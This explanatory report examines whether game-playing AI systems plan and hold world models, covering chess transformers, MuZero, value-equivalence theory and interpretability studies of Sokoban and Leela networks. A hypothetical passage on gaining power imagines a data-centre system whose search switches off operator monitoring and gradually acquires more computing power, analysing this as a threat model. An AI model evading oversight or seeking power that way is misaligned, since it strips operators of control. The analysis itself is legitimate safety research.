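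Carlsmith replied on the same form that they were using different concepts. He found it strange to put so much emphasis on changes to the policy. A network with fixed weights could simulate the results of various actions and decide what to do on that basis. It would have planned, even though its overall mapping from inputs to outputs stayed the same. He was also concerned about planning that a trained policy carries out, whatever the policy's origin. If a system learned to work out schemes for taking over the world, that would be worrying even if it had learned purely from real experience rather than simulation. He also found it hard to see how a system could manage certain tasks, such as building a car from the strange materials of a new planet by a deadline, without predicting the results of its actions.

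The argument continued in the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the December 2021 forum post in which Carlsmith published the reviews. Garfinkel compared AlphaGo with and without its search. The version with search makes better decisions by simulating the results of different moves, and he saw no sense in which the other version does this. If both count as planning, he wrote, he no longer understood what the distinction was or why it mattered. He added that, without search, giving the network more time on a turn doesn't keep improving its decision.

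Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, suggested that the network might be doing something like this internally. He thought it probably wasn't running detailed simulations, but that a much bigger network with much more training would eventually do so, because that would be the simplest way to score well. Garfinkel disagreed, but conceded that on a looser conception of planning, one pass through a network might amount to something like a tree search. He thought it would need a huge number of layers, and that eight were nowhere near enough. Another commenter replied that a search gets much of its benefit from the first few positions it examines, and that designers can repeat layers. Eight is also too low a figure for AlphaGo Zero, whose network in the 40-day run had 79 layers before the final ones that produce the probabilities and the value.

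Carlsmith then proposed calling the two concepts "Joe-planning" and "Ben-planning". In Joe-planning, something like simulations occur and help determine the output in the right way. In Ben-planning, something like simulations occur, and the system's overall policy ends up different and better. To tell them apart, he suggested giving the system an input, letting it run its simulations and respond, and then giving it the same input again. The system is a Ben-planner if the first round of simulations could make the second response better, while a Joe-planner need not improve. Carlsmith agreed that a shallow network would have trouble doing much Joe-planning in practice, and that people usually do both. He cared mainly about Joe-planning, because a system that simulates the results of its actions could detect that gaining power would help it.

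Carlsmith's test does not quite capture Garfinkel's idea. AlphaGo Zero's weights are fixed after training. It keeps the relevant part of its search tree from one move to the next, but if the same position came up in a new game, it would presumably have to search again from scratch and would do no better than before. By this test, the finished program is a Joe-planner but not a Ben-planner, even though AlphaGo's search was Garfinkel's own example of planning. The program passes the test only during training, when the network learns from the results of its searches. Garfinkel's condition about time to think fits his example better, because the finished program can run more simulations when it has more time before a move.

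Joe-planning may also be narrower than what Carlsmith's report requires. He called his definition less than ideal, and he had already said on Open Philanthropy's form that thinking of planning as simulation was more specific than he intended. The heating controller that starts the boiler at 5 a.m. shows how the two could differ. It predicts what the boiler will do and decides on that basis, but the prediction is a single division, which would be a stretch to call a simulation.

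### A chess program that scores each move

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, studied how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave them about 15 billion estimates. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimate from a description of the position and a move.

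The largest network has 270 million parameters. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, $\hat Q(s,a)$. It never computes the board position that a move would produce. It also can't rely on memorised positions, because it solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles when only 1.33% of their starting positions appeared in the training data.

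Ruoss and colleagues compared their chess transformer with Stockfish and with two programs that apply AlphaGo Zero's approach to chess, DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero. The versions of these two programs without search choose moves using either the network's move probabilities or its values.

| Program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1777 | 56.1% |
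| AlphaZero, values only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, values only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The ratings come from games among the programs, so they are not comparable with human ratings. In fast games on Lichess, the transformer reached 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, they suggest that people often resign in lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale, and that programs may punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the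 word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that online ratings run well above those from games played in person, and that nobody has tested any of these networks at the slow time limits of classical chess. "Very strong amateur or better" is probably a safe description, which is already remarkable for a program that does not look ahead explicitly.

### Outcomes and their worth

The transformer is harder to classify than AlphaGo Zero's network because it estimates the chance of winning after every possible move, rather than just picking one. Winning is an outcome, so a table in which one move wins 70% of the time and another 40% is, taken literally, a representation of which actions lead to which outcomes. The transformer can produce these estimates even for positions that weren't in its training data. There is therefore a good case that it has a model of the world on the action-outcome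 reading.

But the table leaves out nearly everything else about the future. An action value is like the sum that the textbook planner calculates for each action, with the transition model and the scores of the resulting positions already combined into one number. Many combinations give the same number, so you can't recover the next position from it. For example, a move that wins a pawn and an attack that gives up the queen could both have a value of 70%. The program also can't chain its predictions, because the network takes a position as input but outputs only a percentage. The table is also limited to one goal. If the player also had to keep her queen until the end, she could no longer choose moves by these values, but she could still use the rules of chess to work out which sequences of moves keep the queen. The network doesn't count as a model of the world on the queryable-model reading,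 because it provides only one value for each action.

The numbers don't even accurately measure the network's own chance of winning. They are estimates from Stockfish, and when Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, Ruoss and colleagues record the chance of winning as 100%, however many moves the checkmate takes. That would be right if Stockfish played the rest of the game, but the network plays it instead. In one game, a smaller version of the transformer could have forced checkmate in three moves, but it played a move that allowed checkmate in five because both moves had the top score. It has no record of its earlier moves, so on the next turn it may switch to another winning plan. As a result, it sometimes draws or even loses a game after reaching a position scored at 100%.

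To work around this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among their program's top five moves when all five score above 99% and Stockfish agrees. They also needed a workaround for the rule that a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The network's only input is the current position, so they added a check that sets a move's value to 50% if it would trigger the rule. The check is a transition model that covers only one move, so it can't stop an opponent from forcing a repetition several moves later.

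These failures matter for the close-enough standard. If we treat the transformer as a planner trying to win, we will predict many of its moves correctly, but we will sometimes be wrong to expect it to finish off a won game. Someone who knows only that it picks the move with the highest score, and that several moves can tie for that score, will predict both the strong play and the failures to finish. So its behaviour in won positions is evidence against counting it as a planner, though its play elsewhere doesn't show this.

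In other cases, behaviour is much weaker evidence of whether a program has a model. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to output Stockfish's preferred move directly, and another to estimate the value of a position. To choose a move with the value network, the program applies the rules of chess to each legal move and compares the resulting positions, so it has a transition model and uses it for one step. In small versions, the network that scores moves solved 83.3% of puzzles, the one that values positions 77.5%, and the one that outputs a move 65.7%. But the network that scores moves was trained on far more examples, and much of its advantage disappeared when all three had the same amount of data. The program with the one-step model did not play best in the original comparison, and a modest difference in strength would be a poor guide to which program had the model.

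### Later programs without search

Networks that play without search have improved since. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the Leela team's *Chessformer*, which is designed to play well rather than to imitate Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Chessformer versions about the size of their own networks play better with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a 15-layer Leela network, choosing each move in a single pass, won all five games against a human rated above 2100.

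Some programs fall between searching deeply and only outputting a move. *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (Hamara, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to place chess positions in an abstract space, with similarly evaluated positions close together. The program picks moves that head towards the favourable regions of this space, which the paper calls planning. It doesn't search deeply, but it does compare where moves lead, so it is closer to a planner than a network that only outputs a move is.

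Miłosz and colleagues addressed a problem similar to the transformer's trouble in won positions. Their starting network, from Leela, had learned to imitate the choices of a search. But the best move for a player who will keep searching may not be the best for one who won't, and a player without search also ends up in different positions. So they had the network play against itself without search and trained it on the results. After about 2,000 training steps, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and the share of the time it found checkmate in four moves rose from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. Another copy, trained only on puzzles, improved most on them but lost about 260 Elo points in play. This is a reason not to infer similar playing strength from the transformer's near tie with AlphaZero on puzzles, and AlphaZero with search was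 in fact 171 Elo points stronger in the tournament.

None of this rules out Kokotajlo's suggestion that a network may do something like a search within its layers. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks of different depths with the same number of parameters. Those with two and four layers solved about half of the puzzles or fewer, those with eight solved nearly 80%, and going beyond 16 didn't help further. They note that extra layers could let a network perform the repeated steps that a search needs, but deeper networks might do better for other reasons. More direct evidence has to come from inside the network, where work cited by Miłosz and colleagues found signs of looking ahead to future moves.

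## MuZero and models that predict only what matters for reward

Carlsmith's first example of an agentic planner is MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and 57 Atari video games. AlphaZero simulates moves using game rules that its designers programmed. MuZero runs almost the same search, but replaces those rules with a model it learns from its own games. DeepMind trains this model only to predict rewards, results and good moves, so it isn't obvious what the model represents.

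### Three functions and what they learn to predict

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions that MuZero learns together:

$$z_0=e(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (r_k,z_k)=g(z_{k-1},a_k),\qquad (p_k,v_k)=f(z_k).$$

The representation function, $e$, turns what MuZero has observed, such as the last eight positions in a game of Go, into a hidden state $z_0$, which is an array of numbers. The dynamics function, $g$, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function, $f$, takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and a value, which estimates the rewards still to come. To consider a sequence of three actions, MuZero applies $e$ once and $g$ three times.

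The search works like AlphaZero's, but with hidden states in place of board positions. MuZero receives a list of legal moves only for the actual position. Deeper in the search, it can consider illegal moves and continue past the point where the game would have ended. This causes little trouble in practice, because the network quickly learns to give a very low probability to moves that never occur in its games.

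To train the functions, DeepMind takes a stretch of a recorded game, applies $g$ to the next five actions that MuZero actually took, and compares the predictions with the record. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

$$\ell_t=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k},r_k)+\ell^{v}(G_{t+k},v_k)+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},p_k)\Big]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term compares the predicted reward with the reward MuZero received, $u$. The second compares the predicted value with a target, $G$. In board games the target is the final result, and in Atari it is the reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the reward after that. The third compares the predicted move probabilities with those the search produced, $\pi$. The last term keeps the network's parameters, $\theta$, small.

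No term in MuZero's training loss compares the hidden state $z_k$ with the board or screen $k$ steps later. If clouds drift across the background of an Atari game without affecting the score, the hidden state can leave them out. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this because they wanted the agent to be free to invent whatever rules for the game helped it plan best.

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero at Go with a smaller network. Searching with its learned model also worked as well as searching with the real rules when both had up to ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. Extra search helped much less in Atari, where scores levelled off at around 100 simulations per move and the network played well even without search. The researchers suggest that the Atari models may be less accurate. So a trained MuZero clearly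 uses its model to choose moves in Go, but relies on it much less in Atari.

### When a wrong model is good enough

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of what such models have to get right. An agent can't represent everything about its environment, so they argue that it should represent what affects its planning. Their definition uses the Bellman update, a standard step in calculating how good a policy is:

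$$(B_\pi v)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Here $v$ is any function that gives each state a score, $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The update calculates a score for the current state from the scores of the states that might come next. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

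Suppose a delivery robot at a junction can go east or west, and driving on to its charger from either corridor earns 10 points. With $\gamma=0.9$, each turn is worth $0.9\times 10=9$ points at the junction. A model that merges the corridors into a single state worth 10 points also gives each turn a value of 9. This model wrongly implies that east and west lead to the same place, but it is value equivalent for any policy that drives straight on to the charger.

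But suppose the west corridor also has a door to a control room, where the robot could give itself a reward of 50 points, while the east corridor has only a wall in the same place. A policy of trying to go through at that point would earn 50 points in the west corridor and nothing in the east. The merged model has to assign this policy the same value in both corridors, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. If the robot has always driven past the door, its past rewards don't reveal this error.

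Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions leaves fewer value-equivalent models. If the sets are rich enough, only a perfect model of the environment remains. So calling a model value equivalent means little unless we know which policies and functions the equivalence covers.

In a second paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues require only that the model give the correct long-run value for each policy. Even when this must hold for every possible policy, many different models can qualify, and the best policy according to any of them is also best in the real environment. In one of their models, of a grid of four rooms, an agent often moved diagonally. This was impossible in the actual grid, but the errors balanced out and every policy had the right value. So a model can be quite wrong about what happens next and still be perfect for planning,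 at least for one particular reward.

This guarantee depends on covering all the policies, or at least all those that don't choose at random. If one is missing, the model may misjudge it, and if that policy is the best one, the planner may choose a worse one. MuZero's training covers far fewer policies. Grimm and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss reduces the model's error for a single policy, the one MuZero is currently following. When they added a loss term for policies it had followed earlier, its Atari scores improved slightly. The robot's earlier policies would not have helped with the door, though, because the robot never tried the door while following them.

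The loss has other problems in environments that involve chance. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show that losses of this kind, as normally used, don't always lead to the correct model and value function. To see roughly why, suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal probability. A model that correctly picks one of the two at random will disagree with the actual outcome half the time, for an average squared error of 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 has an average squared error of 25, even though no such state exists.

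*Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives two examples in which a model's accuracy doesn't match its usefulness. In the first, a tiny error in the probability of reaching a goal reverses the ranking of two actions, so the planner chooses the worse one. In the second, the model always gets one feature of the final state wrong, but the reward doesn't depend on that feature, so the model gives every policy exactly the right value.

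### Testing MuZero's model on unfamiliar actions

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero's model evaluates behaviour other than MuZero's own. The researchers trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the sequence would really earn.

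The models' predictions for the agents' own behaviour were very accurate over a few steps, but the errors grew over longer sequences, even within the five or ten steps that the training covered. So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data.

He and colleagues next ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three games, the model's error tended to be larger for less likely sequences. The pattern seemed to grow clearer with more training, perhaps because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

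Many of those sequences would be silly things to do, so a planner might not need to evaluate them well. For this reason, He and colleagues also tested the models on good policies. They saved each agent at different stages of training and used its early models to evaluate its later, better policies. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Such errors limit planning, because searching longer won't find a better policy if the model gives that policy a low value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

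Finally, He and colleagues tested the models in planning. MuZero's search normally favours moves that the network gives a high probability. They compared this with a "free search" that started with no preference between moves. They also replaced the network's value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend more on the model itself.

| Game | Agents | Training steps | Free search with the learned model | Search guided by the network's move probabilities |
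|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 30 | 100,000 | Worked to some degree, but much worse than with the true model | Better than the network alone |
| Lunar Lander | 30 | 1 million | Failed completely | Better than the network alone |
| Breakout | 20 | 500,000 | Failed completely | No better than the network alone |

Even where guided search beat the network alone, the gain was much smaller than with a true model of the game. In AlphaZero, the network's probabilities save time by directing the search towards promising moves. He et al. found that in MuZero these probabilities also keep the search among actions that the model predicts well. They speculate that much of the model's benefit comes from helping the network learn better values and moves, rather than from finding new plans.

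In Go, MuZero's model supported searches far longer than those in training, but the network also guided those searches, so they mostly examined moves that a strong player might consider. MuZero's success in Go therefore doesn't show that its model would be accurate about strange moves. However, the Cart Pole agents had tiny networks, with hidden states of only eight numbers, and larger models might generalise better. He and colleagues also warn that their conclusions may not apply to systems with other losses, such as those that train a model to reconstruct what the agent sees.

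### The same problem in later models

More recent work on other kinds of learned model has found a similar problem. *Deep SPI* (2025) calls it the "out-of-trajectory" problem. A model may be accurate on average over the data an agent has collected but unreliable once a new policy departs from the old one. In its example, the best plan according to the model takes the agent to a region where every action has a negative reward.

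Planning makes this worse because a planner looks for actions with high predicted values, and some predictions are high only by mistake. Suppose 100 actions are all really worth 0, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking action will seem to be worth about 2.5. With ten actions, it would seem to be worth about 1.5. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) warns of this kind of over-optimism in models that predict video, especially for actions that are rare in the training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) adds that small errors accumulate as the planner predicts further ahead.

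One remedy is to keep plans close to familiar behaviour. The robot planner in *Back on Track* (2026) considers only actions near those its usual policy would choose, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Another is to let the agent try its plans and learn from the results. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) compares active agents, which collect their own data, with passive agents, which learn from another agent's data. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, an active agent tends to go there, and the new data correct the model. A passive agent never gets this correction, so its policy can keep exploiting the error.

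### States made of predictions

On the queryable-model reading, MuZero has a model of the world because it can predict the results of actions it has never taken, though sometimes badly, and can chain those predictions. But it predicts only rewards, values and likely moves. A much older proposal describes what a model would need in order to predict everything the agent would observe.

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) illustrates the idea with an example that we can picture as a row of five rooms. An agent can "float", which moves it one room left or right at random (or leaves it in place if it hits an end wall), or "reset", which sends it to the room on the far right. The agent can't see which room it is in. It sees a 1 if it resets when it is already in the far-right room, and a 0 otherwise.

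A standard model would track the probability of being in each room. Littman and colleagues' model instead tracks predictions about *tests*. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "reset, see 1". Its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. Just after a reset, the prediction for "reset, see 1" is 1. It is 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it eventually falls to 0.2.

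The agent can't distinguish one float from two by this number alone, but it can if it also keeps the prediction for "float, see 0, reset, see 1". The two predictions are 0.5 and 0.5 after one float, and 0.5 and 0.375 after two. Together they are enough to predict the result of any test, so they completely describe the agent's situation, even though neither refers to a room.

In general, let $P(t\mid h)$ be the prediction for test $t$ after a history $h$. The predictions for a set of core tests, $q_1,\dots,q_n$, form a *predictive state representation* if, for every test and every history,

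$$P(t\mid h)=F_t\big(P(q_1\mid h),\dots,P(q_n\mid h)\big)$$

for some function $F_t$ that doesn't depend on the history. Littman and colleagues prove that if the functions are linear, the number of core tests never has to exceed the number of hidden states in the smallest standard model. In the example, the linear version needs five tests, one for each room.

This is an exact form of the queryable-model reading. Each test corresponds to a question of the form "what would I see if I did this?", and the state must contain enough information to answer all of them, including those about actions the agent has never tried. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) specifies that the actions in tests are interventions, not observations. For example, a house's heating records might show that rooms are often cold when the boiler starts, because people turn it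 on when they are cold. The test concerns what would happen if the agent started the boiler, regardless of why people usually start it.

The definition also clarifies what MuZero's hidden state can omit. "Try the door, see it open" is a test with different answers in the robot's two corridors, so a predictive state representation must distinguish the corridors even if nothing valuable is behind the door. MuZero's loss requires this only if the difference affects rewards, values or moves in its training data. We could therefore call a model queryable *for a given set of tests*, rather than simply queryable or not. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser standard. It defines world models as operators that support "intervention-aware transition queries" and includes MuZero among its examples.

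However, the definition specifies only what a state must contain. Littman and colleagues could only speculate about how a system might learn such a state. A system that learned from a narrow range of behaviour could make the same sorts of mistakes about unfamiliar actions as MuZero does.

### Could such a model represent gaining power?

Strategic awareness requires models that represent the results of gaining power with reasonable accuracy. MuZero's games don't involve power over people, but a similar system might run a data centre and receive a reward for each job it completes. Suppose its operators monitor it, and it has never interfered with the monitoring. If the monitoring has never affected its rewards, the model's hidden state may not record whether the monitoring is on. If the search included switching the monitoring off, the model would still predict completed jobs, but that prediction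 might well be wrong. It also would not describe how the operators would respond, so the system would do badly on Carlsmith's "what would happen if" questions.

But a system might not need such a description to seek power. If switching off the monitoring would let it complete more jobs, the model would only need to give that action the right value for the search to choose it. The model wouldn't have to represent operators or monitoring as such. By the close-enough standard, we could say that the system understands the benefits of avoiding oversight, as long as this correctly predicts what it does. So accurate values could support some power-seeking without the broader understanding that Carlsmith's questions test for. However, it's unclear how the system would get accurate values for actions so unlike anything it had done before.

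It might get them gradually. Suppose the system requests slightly more computing power than usual and completes more jobs as a result. Its model then becomes more accurate about the effects of extra computing power, and a larger request is less unfamiliar. The active agents in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* improve their models in roughly this way. But this works only for power that a system can gain in small steps and learn from. A system can't practise permanently escaping human control, so it would have to predict the results from other experience. Tests by He and colleagues suggest that a model like MuZero's would do this poorly, although they are much weaker evidence about a system with far broader training.

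An inaccurate model also wouldn't necessarily make the system safe. Its search might choose to switch off the monitoring because the model overestimated the benefits. Such a system would lack strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, but it could still do harm by trying to gain power, even if the attempt failed. Guiding the search towards familiar actions makes this less likely, but it also makes the system less likely to find good new plans, so its developers would have a reason to loosen the restriction.

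## Networks that learned to look ahead without being given a model

MuZero learns its model, but its designers decided it would have one and wrote the search that uses it. Many other game-playing networks have no built-in model or search. Researchers have closely examined two of them for signs of planning. One plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and the other is the Leela chess network playing without its usual search. Each takes in a position and outputs a move. If either contains a model of the world, training must have produced that model because it led to better moves.

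### Extra time in Sokoban

A Sokoban player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained several networks on 900,000 of these puzzles. They used model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to its rewards without giving it a model or requiring it to learn one. Their best network was recurrent, meaning it carried an internal state from one step to the next. It had three layers and ran through them three times before each move. Its state had the same layout as the puzzle, with a set of numbers for each square.

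After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of the test puzzles. A large ResNet, a type of feedforward network, solved 96%, and a network designed to run forward simulations solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues looked for three signs of planning in a network's behaviour: coping with new situations, learning from little data and making good use of extra time. They didn't define planning by what happens inside the network, because that could exclude one that copied a planner's choices almost perfectly but worked differently inside. Their approach resembles Carlsmith's close-enough standard. Garfinkel thought the third sign, use of extra time, was the most relevant. To test for it, they held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a puzzle, so that the network kept running on the same picture. The network then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty puzzles, while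 a simpler recurrent network didn't improve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and investigated why extra time helps. The network could solve some puzzles only with six extra steps. Without them, it tended to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The player also sometimes walks in a circle without touching any box, even though every step slightly reduces the reward. Holding the player still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the player usually followed the same path afterward. So most of the circles seem to give the network more time to compute before it makes a move it can't undo.

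None of this shows what the network is computing. It mostly passes information between neighbouring squares, so extra runs could help with any calculation that depends on distant parts of the board, whether or not it involves planning.

### Reading routes from the network's state

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a model-free agent that plays Sokoban in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They define a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They guessed that a Sokoban plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each fact can be one of the four directions or "never".

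They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to read these facts from the network's activations. If $g$ is the list of 32 activations for a square in one layer, the probe gives each value $k$ a score

$$l_k=w_k\cdot g$$

and picks the value with the highest score. The training data come from watching what the player later did. Such a probe has only 160 parameters, which matters because a large probe might work out the route for itself instead of finding it in the network. As a further check, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the puzzle itself rather than on the activations, and these did far worse.

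When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a longer route replaced an early one that turned out to be blocked. The routes also became more accurate when the player stood still for five steps. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about the same stage as the researchers could reliably decode its routes with the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar probe could predict box moves up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy.

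However, a network that represents its future moves may not represent their effects. The delivery robot could store tomorrow's route as a list of turns without storing where any turn leads. The box directions are slightly better evidence, since boxes are part of the environment, but the probes still don't show that the network computes the effects of a push. They also don't show that it uses the routes, because a probe can easily read information that has no effect on what the network does.

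### Changing the routes

To test for use, Bush and colleagues changed the activations and watched what the player did. If they wanted the network to represent value $k$ at a square, they added the probe's own vector for that value:

$$g\leftarrow g+w_k.$$

The researchers built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which a box could. The network normally chose the short route. The researchers wrote "never" onto squares along that route and the appropriate direction onto the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the player then solved the puzzle by the long route.

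This worked in 90% to 99% of the walking puzzles and 56% to 81% of the box puzzles, depending on which layer the researchers changed. Adding random vectors of a similar size worked in about 30% of the walking puzzles and 4% to 32% of the box puzzles. In the examples they show, the rest of the route changed too, as if the network had made a new plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried a harder version on ordinary difficult puzzles. They made the smallest change to the activations $h$ that would raise the probe's score for the desired value to a chosen level $\alpha$:

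$$h'=h+\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha-h\cdot p),$$

where $p$ is the probe's vector for that value. They then measured how often the player's action changed as intended. The "best case" in the table counts a success if they could induce at least one of the alternative moves without an obvious dead end. The F1 score combines how often a probe's positive answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds.

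| What the probe reads | F1 score | Action changed, average | Action changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction the player will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box she will push next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target she will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box is fairly accurate, but changing the activations it reads rarely changes what the player does. The network may not use this information, or the probe may be reading activations that only correlate with the ones the network uses. The second seems to have happened with the probe for the player's own moves. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later identified the relevant activations by inspection, and changing them directly raised the success rate of these interventions from 21% to 53%.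 They think the rate is still low because these activations matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. This may also help explain why Bush's team had much more success in puzzles where the player first had a clear walk to the boxes.

Interventions can mislead as well. The highest success rate in the 2025 study, 99.7%, came from changing activations that hold only the next action, just before the output, so it doesn't show whether the network looked ahead. To apply the use condition, we need a probe (or something like it) to show that the activations concern what happens later, and an intervention to show that they help to select what happens now. The routes in the Sokoban network pass both tests. To learn whether those routes depend on predictions about the effects of pushes, we would have to study how the network constructs them.

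### How the network constructs a route

Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read much of the plan without any probes. The network's state has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. The researchers classified 59 of them as "path channels". In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high number on a square means a box there will go right. When they repeatedly erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 path channels chosen at random.

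A route starts with activations next to the boxes, the targets and the player. Sets of weights called plan extension kernels then lengthen it. If a box on one square is due to go right, a kernel raises the "right" activation on the next square along. Another kernel extends routes backwards from the targets. The kernels that turn corners are weaker, so routes tend to run straight where they can.

Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers, which stop the route. The kernels can also carry these negative numbers back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets a different route develop. Where two routes conflict on a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. In one puzzle, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first, but one soon disappeared. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions,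 both routes remained active.

Taufeeque's team describe the kernels as containing "some components of a transition model", which seems right. The kernels encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right, and the next part of the route begins from that new square. So the network chains the effects of its actions, unlike a robot with a stored list of turns. It also does this on boards it has never seen. Although training used only 10 by 10 boards, the network solved a 40 by 40 puzzle after the researchers made the kernels 1.4 times as strong.

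This is enough for the action-outcome reading, and it avoids the dispute over implicit representation raised by the rule "at the junction, turn left". The case for a queryable model is weaker. The network can work out where a new series of pushes would take a box, but these studies don't show that it can predict the whole board after any action we might choose, including how the moved box would get in the way of the others. It may be able to predict only what it needs to build a route.

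It is also debatable whether the network compares plans by their results. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the one with the highest value. The 2025 paper shows that competing routes exist in the network and that one suppresses the other. It likens the routes' activations to values, because targets raise them and obstacles lower them.

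But the activations don't include a penalty for longer routes. The network usually takes the shorter route because the path growing along it reaches the box sooner, which gives it a head start over the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this quirk to make the network take the longer of two routes. By the close-enough standard this may not matter much, since treating the network as preferring short routes gives the right predictions in most puzzles. It matters more for their further claim that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. That claim relies on treating the activations as values, and they acknowledge several differences between the two.

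### Looking ahead in chess

The Leela network is far larger, and nobody has described its workings in this much detail. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It is a feedforward transformer. Each of the board's 64 squares has its own activations in each layer, and components called attention heads move information between squares.

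Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which rules of thumb would probably fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They kept a puzzle only if a much smaller network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of 10% or less, while Leela gave each of them at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In a typical one, White gives up a knight, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook delivers checkmate on the third move, counting both players' moves.

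Their main method was activation patching. They changed the board slightly, for example by removing a pawn, so that the winning move became bad but the smaller network's choice hardly changed. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the activations for one square, in one layer, from the run on the changed board into the run on the original. If Leela then gave the winning move a lower probability, that square must have held information that Leela's choice depended on.

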